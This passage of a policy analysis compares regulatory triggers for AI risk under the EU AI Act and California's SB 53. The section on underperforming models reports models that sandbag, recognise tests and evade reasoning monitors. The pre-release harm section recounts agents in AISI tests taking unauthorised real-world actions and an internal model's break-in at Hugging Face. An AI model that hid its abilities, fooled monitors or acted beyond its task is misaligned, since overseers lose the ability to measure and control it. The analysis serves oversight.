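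California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Regulators could also ask for the model's results under both the old and new thresholds, which would show whether the change had altered the decision. To counter under-testing, the Code of Practice requires providers to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the effort that a realistic attacker could make. It also normally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the provider can't find qualified ones.

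### Models that underperform or recognise a test

A model can also make test results unreliable by deliberately underperforming, or by recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did, and that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that models may be better at acting covertly, and more often aware of tests, than the company believes.

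Improved behaviour is hard to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 when researchers replayed the situation from AISI's July test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If awareness explains most of it, the models might behave worse in ordinary use than in the test.

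The problem affects failures much more than successes, because a model can hide an ability but can't break into a hardened network without having the ability to do so. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence of capability, whatever they believed about the situation. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence of inability, though nothing in the published results suggests that it was holding back.

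Researchers have proposed several remedies. An evaluator can briefly train the model on similar tasks, since a model that is hiding an ability should improve faster than one that has to learn it. A model that scores far below its results on closely related tasks may also be hiding an ability. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work and keeping their contents secret. They can also examine the model's reasoning or internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, though reading the reasoning becomes less reliable as models get better at evading monitors.

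A safety margin helps with all of these sources of error because it sets the trigger below the dangerous level. If a developer considers a 40% success rate on some attack unacceptable, and thinks the true rate could be twice the measured one because the model's ability was hidden or poorly elicited, it should act when the measured rate reaches 20%. Some models that are not dangerous will also reach the lower trigger, and the size of the margin depends on a guess about how much the test missed.

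## What deployment shows about use, reach and incidents

A capability evaluation estimates what a model could do. Once the model is deployed, an authority can also observe how many people use it, what they use it for and what goes wrong. Triggers based on these facts can cover harms that no test of the model would reveal, but most of these triggers apply only after deployment.

### High-risk uses and general products

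The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is a trigger of this kind. Nobody has yet seen how well it works, because the main duties attached to it don't start until December 2027.

The list depends on the provider's stated purpose, which reveals less about how people use a product the more tasks the product can do. The list therefore suits a product built for one job, such as software that ranks job applicants, better than it suits a general assistant. For example, a company might sell an assistant for writing and research, and a recruiter might paste in 200 CVs and ask for the best ten. Recruitment is on the list, but the company never offered the assistant for it. Article 25 could make the recruiter's employer responsible as the provider of a high-risk system, but an authority would first have to find out what the recruiter typed.

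Generality also affects who supervises the product. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 2026 amendment by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both the model and the system. National authorities supervise some uses instead, including those by courts, border authorities and financial institutions. The same assistant could therefore have different supervisors at a publisher and a bank.

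### Counting the people who use a model

Other deployment triggers are based on the number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This excludes people who only read an article that a chatbot wrote. Including indirect exposure would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model, so the measure would no longer distinguish between models.

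Their study, one of the six for the Joint Research Centre, is mainly about bias. A chatbot might present one side of a political argument slightly more favourably, or make every nurse in its stories a woman. The effect on any one user may be tiny, but if 30 million people use the chatbot, the effects could together change public opinion. This can happen without misuse, and the model only has to be good enough for people to want to use it.

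Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they say it is almost certainly causing harm already. They support the second claim with a plausible mechanism and examples, not with measurements of how far any chatbot has shifted opinion.

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists reach among the criteria for placing a model in the upper tier. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption has less effect than the one for 10²⁵ FLOP because it settles only one of the criteria for designation.

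It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model as posing systemic risk because it is widely used, if it lacks high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 of the AI Act says a model can pose systemic risk through either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. But the binding definition in Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to take reach into account and present it as one criterion among several.

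The duties would not fit the risk very well either. Röttger and colleagues found that the main risks in the third draft of the Code of Practice all came from frontier capabilities, while discrimination and harm to democracy were among the secondary risks. Protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce political bias. The provider of a popular, moderately capable model could include tests for bias in the required risk reports, but it would also have to meet duties designed for much more dangerous models.

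### What a user count includes

Röttger and colleagues propose that every large host of general-purpose models report monthly figures to the authority, which would add them up for each model. A host is anyone who makes a model available, including a company that offers someone else's model. Each host would report the number of registered users, the number of internet addresses used by unregistered visitors, and the number of customers who connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). A person would count only after sending more than a set number of requests in the month.

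API customers are the hardest to interpret because one of them may serve millions of people. Take a model with these invented monthly figures:

| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| Registered users of the developer's chatbot | 2,000,000 |
| Internet addresses of unregistered visitors | 40,000 |
| API customers | 3,000 |
| Users of a homework app that one API customer runs | 5,000,000 |

The developer can see only the first three, which total 2,043,000. If the homework company also reports, the total is 7,043,000. Some people may be counted twice because they use both products, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to have a negligible effect.

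They reject measures that outsiders could collect, such as downloads, news coverage and online searches, because these show how well known a model is, not how many people use it. Surveys also fail, because the upper tier applies to models, and people who know they use ChatGPT often don't know which model answered them.

The authority would therefore depend on what companies report. Many hosts didn't develop the models they offer, so it matters whether the AI Act allows the authority to demand these reports, which Röttger and colleagues don't address. They would require reports from hosts with thousands of users, which is probably a few hundred companies, and treat reach as relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. Since nobody knows the current totals, they suggest collecting figures for several months before setting the thresholds.

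### What incident databases record

An authority could also wait for evidence of harm and then regulate whatever caused it. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, shows an even sharper increase in reports since January 2025.

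The 55% rise in the first database's total doesn't mean that danger rose by 55%. If the use of AI doubled over the same period, incidents per user fell by about 22%. Schwab and colleagues treat the figures as incomplete but as a sign of a rising trend.

Public databases also record some harms much more reliably than others. A fake video of a politician makes the news, but a tenant wrongly rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved. A failure inside a company usually becomes public only if the company or an employee discloses it. In a comparison that Schwab and colleagues discuss, Gomez and colleagues found that California's and the EU's reporting rules include no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

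The number of incidents depends on what counts as a single incident. In one set of tests in July 2026, AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, in 10 separate runs. AISI says these were not 19 separate incidents, because most came from one connected series of events, but a database could reasonably record one incident, ten or nineteen.

The larger problem in comparing triggers is that a list of incidents leaves out the models that caused none. The list may show that a trigger missed a harmful model, but not how many harmless models the trigger would have covered. It is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing none in five years (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

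### Sexual deepfakes

Documented harms can still show what kind of trigger would have applied. On 2 December 2026, the EU began to prohibit AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or sexual abuse material involving children (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban's wording covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

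The ban depends on what a system produces and whether the person shown agreed. A generality trigger would miss an app whose model only alters photographs of people, and a compute trigger probably would too. A capability evaluation could show that the model can produce such pictures, but not whether the people in them consented. A count of users would understate the harm, because those people may never have used the app.

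General-purpose products can cause the same harm as dedicated nudification apps. *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa* (Simões, 2026) links the EU ban to the controversy over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok's main purpose is not to undress people, so a rule limited to products sold for that purpose would have missed it. The new ban avoids this problem. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as a way to detect abuse. Forbidding it in the terms of service would not be enough.

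Even a well-chosen trigger has to be enforced. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that research for Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools.

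One afternoon is too short a time to judge a ban. But the sites were already easy to identify by what they offered, so a better test of their models would not have helped much. The authorities struggle to make the operators comply or to cut off their access to customers, so the Commission's questions to app stores and social networks may matter more than a technical threshold.

### Companion chatbots

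Character.AI offered chatbots that played characters and kept users company. In October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits show what kind of danger a regulator would have had to look for, but they are allegations and can't show how often companion chatbots harm people.

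The alleged danger came from the product and the people using it. A young person might talk to the same character for hours a day and come to depend on it. A company could use the same underlying model to summarise invoices without creating that danger. Generality, training compute and tests of hacking ability would not distinguish the two products. An evaluation that simulated months of conversation with a vulnerable teenager could help, but the evaluator would first need to know that the model was going into a companion product.

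A trigger based on use fits better, though the EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include companionship. The AI Act separately prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, but only if they distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority would have to show this for each product. A duty on every companion service open to children would be easier to apply, because the authority would only need to show what the service offers and who can use it.

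Reach is also a poor trigger here because a chatbot that encourages even one child to self-harm has done serious damage. Reach matters more for a bias that barely affects each user, which becomes a public problem only if millions of people use the model.

### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, the order of preference is almost reversed. Hacking is already illegal, and an attacker won't register a use or report an incident. The attacker may also run an open-weight model privately, where nobody else can see what it is doing. A capability evaluation measures the danger much more directly, and a regulator can use compute to decide which new models to evaluate first.

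That approach may provide only a few months' warning. AISI reports on its website that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January could appear in a model anyone can download between May and August. The authority could use the interval to help defenders repair their software, but after that it could not rely on the first developer's safeguards.

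The table summarises how each trigger would probably apply to these cases.

| Case | Generality | Compute | Capability evaluation | Use or output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App that only makes sexual deepfakes | Misses it | Probably misses it | Detects the ability, not the lack of consent | Covers it |
| General chatbot that makes them | Covers the model | Covers it if large enough | Detects the ability, not the lack of consent | Covers it |
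| Companion chatbot for teenagers | Usually covers the model, but not the particular danger | Depends on the model | Helps only if the test resembles the product | Covers it if the law names this use |
| Criminal using a model to attack a network | Covers most suitable models, along with many harmless ones | Covers frontier models, but may miss later ones | Closest to the danger | Usually applies too late |

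### Harm before release

A model can do harm before it reaches the public, contrary to the assumption behind deployment triggers. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. The agents took these actions while trying to complete the task AISI had set, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI (2026) confirmed in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm, though in several cases this had depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

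AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look unsolvable within the agent's limits. The rate of 10 in 122 runs therefore doesn't estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

OpenAI's case is stronger evidence against waiting for a model's release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The model had no public users to count and no customer use for an authority to classify. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models, so a compute threshold would probably have covered it.

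Anthropic had also disclosed incidents involving its models. Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, reports that some commentators suspected the developers of staging a publicity stunt. AISI's disclosure a few days later makes that less likely, because a government institute does not sell AI models.

These events also show a limit of using capability evaluations to trigger legal requirements, because the harm occurred during the evaluations. If a law required secure testing facilities only for models already proved dangerous, a model's first dangerous test would take place outside such a facility. Before testing begins, a developer can use compute to decide how carefully to isolate a model. Schwab and colleagues similarly criticize use-based prohibitions because "enforcement waits on harm".

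### Models that a company uses only itself

California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The EU AI Act has no such explicit rule, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act covers most internal use.

The EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose model once its provider places it on the EU market, but it applies to an AI system as soon as the provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. On this reading, a company that gives its engineers in Paris a coding assistant based on an unreleased model would have duties for the model as well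 as the assistant.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have an odd result. The Act would cover a company's internal system if it ran on a narrow model but not if it ran on a general-purpose one, even though general-purpose models are usually more capable and may pose systemic risk.

Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's note for developers, says that purely internal use is generally outside the EU AI Act if the model isn't essential for providing a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. Freshfields, another law firm, lists use for certain internal processes among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, so a model used only in-house can still fall under the Act.

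The table applies the two readings to invented uses by a company in the EU. The answers are probable, not settled.

| Internal use | Weil's reading | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising notes of staff meetings | Outside the Act | Covered |
| Ranking the company's own job applicants | Covered, because it affects people's rights | Covered |
| Writing code for a chatbot the company sells | Covered if essential to the chatbot | Covered |
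| Studying how models work, with a model trained only for that study | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |

The last example falls under the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). Pistillo interprets the exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research meant to develop a product or improve its manufacture. On this reading, an experiment on a small model built to display a particular fault would be scientific research, but using a powerful model to train the company's next product would not.

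This distinction matters most for AI that helps build its successors. A developer may have good commercial reasons not to release its strongest research model, so the model that most influences future systems could have no outside users. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) discusses OpenAI's research model and warns companies not to assume that unreleased models fall outside the Act.

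Pistillo argues that the exemption for testing in Article 2(8) ends when a company starts using the model internally, not when it releases the model to the public. If so, whether the exemption covered OpenAI's July tests could depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for other work, and whether any of that use counted as taking place in the EU.

The gap is smaller for a model that a company later sells, because the Code of Practice also requires signatories to assess the model during development. A company that never intends to release a model could try to avoid these duties altogether.

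### Avoiding duties without changing the model

Avoiding a deployment trigger may require only a change in the paperwork or in who has access.

A provider can disclaim a use, such as recruitment, by forbidding it in its terms, even if it knows that many customers use its assistant that way. An authority could look instead at evidence of actual use, such as advertisements, customer support records and the templates the provider supplies. Another remedy is to require technical safeguards regardless of the terms, as the new deepfake ban does. This works for outputs the system can recognise and block, but it would work less well for recruitment, because a request to compare two people's experience could come from an employer, a biographer or a football fan.

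User counts are easier to manipulate. A company could sell access through one reseller and report one business customer instead of 10,000. It could also split its users among almost identical versions of a model. If the threshold were five million users, a company with 12 million could stay below it by offering four versions with three million users each. The authority would need rules for counting customers behind resellers and for treating closely related versions as one model. Röttger and colleagues' proposal partly addresses the reseller problem by requiring companies that run popular apps to report their own users.

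A company that keeps a model in-house avoids any trigger based on reach and, if Weil's reading is right, may also avoid the AI Act. It gives up the income from selling the model, but that loss is smaller if the model is valuable mainly for speeding up the company's own research.

A company can also withhold a product from a market. Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the AI Act to explicitly exclude EU use in their contracts. This may be a genuine business decision, and it reduces some risks, since a chatbot that Europeans can't use is unlikely to influence many of them. But it does much less to prevent attacks over the internet, because an agent running in a Texas data centre can damage a hospital's network in Lyon even if nobody in France can buy the model.
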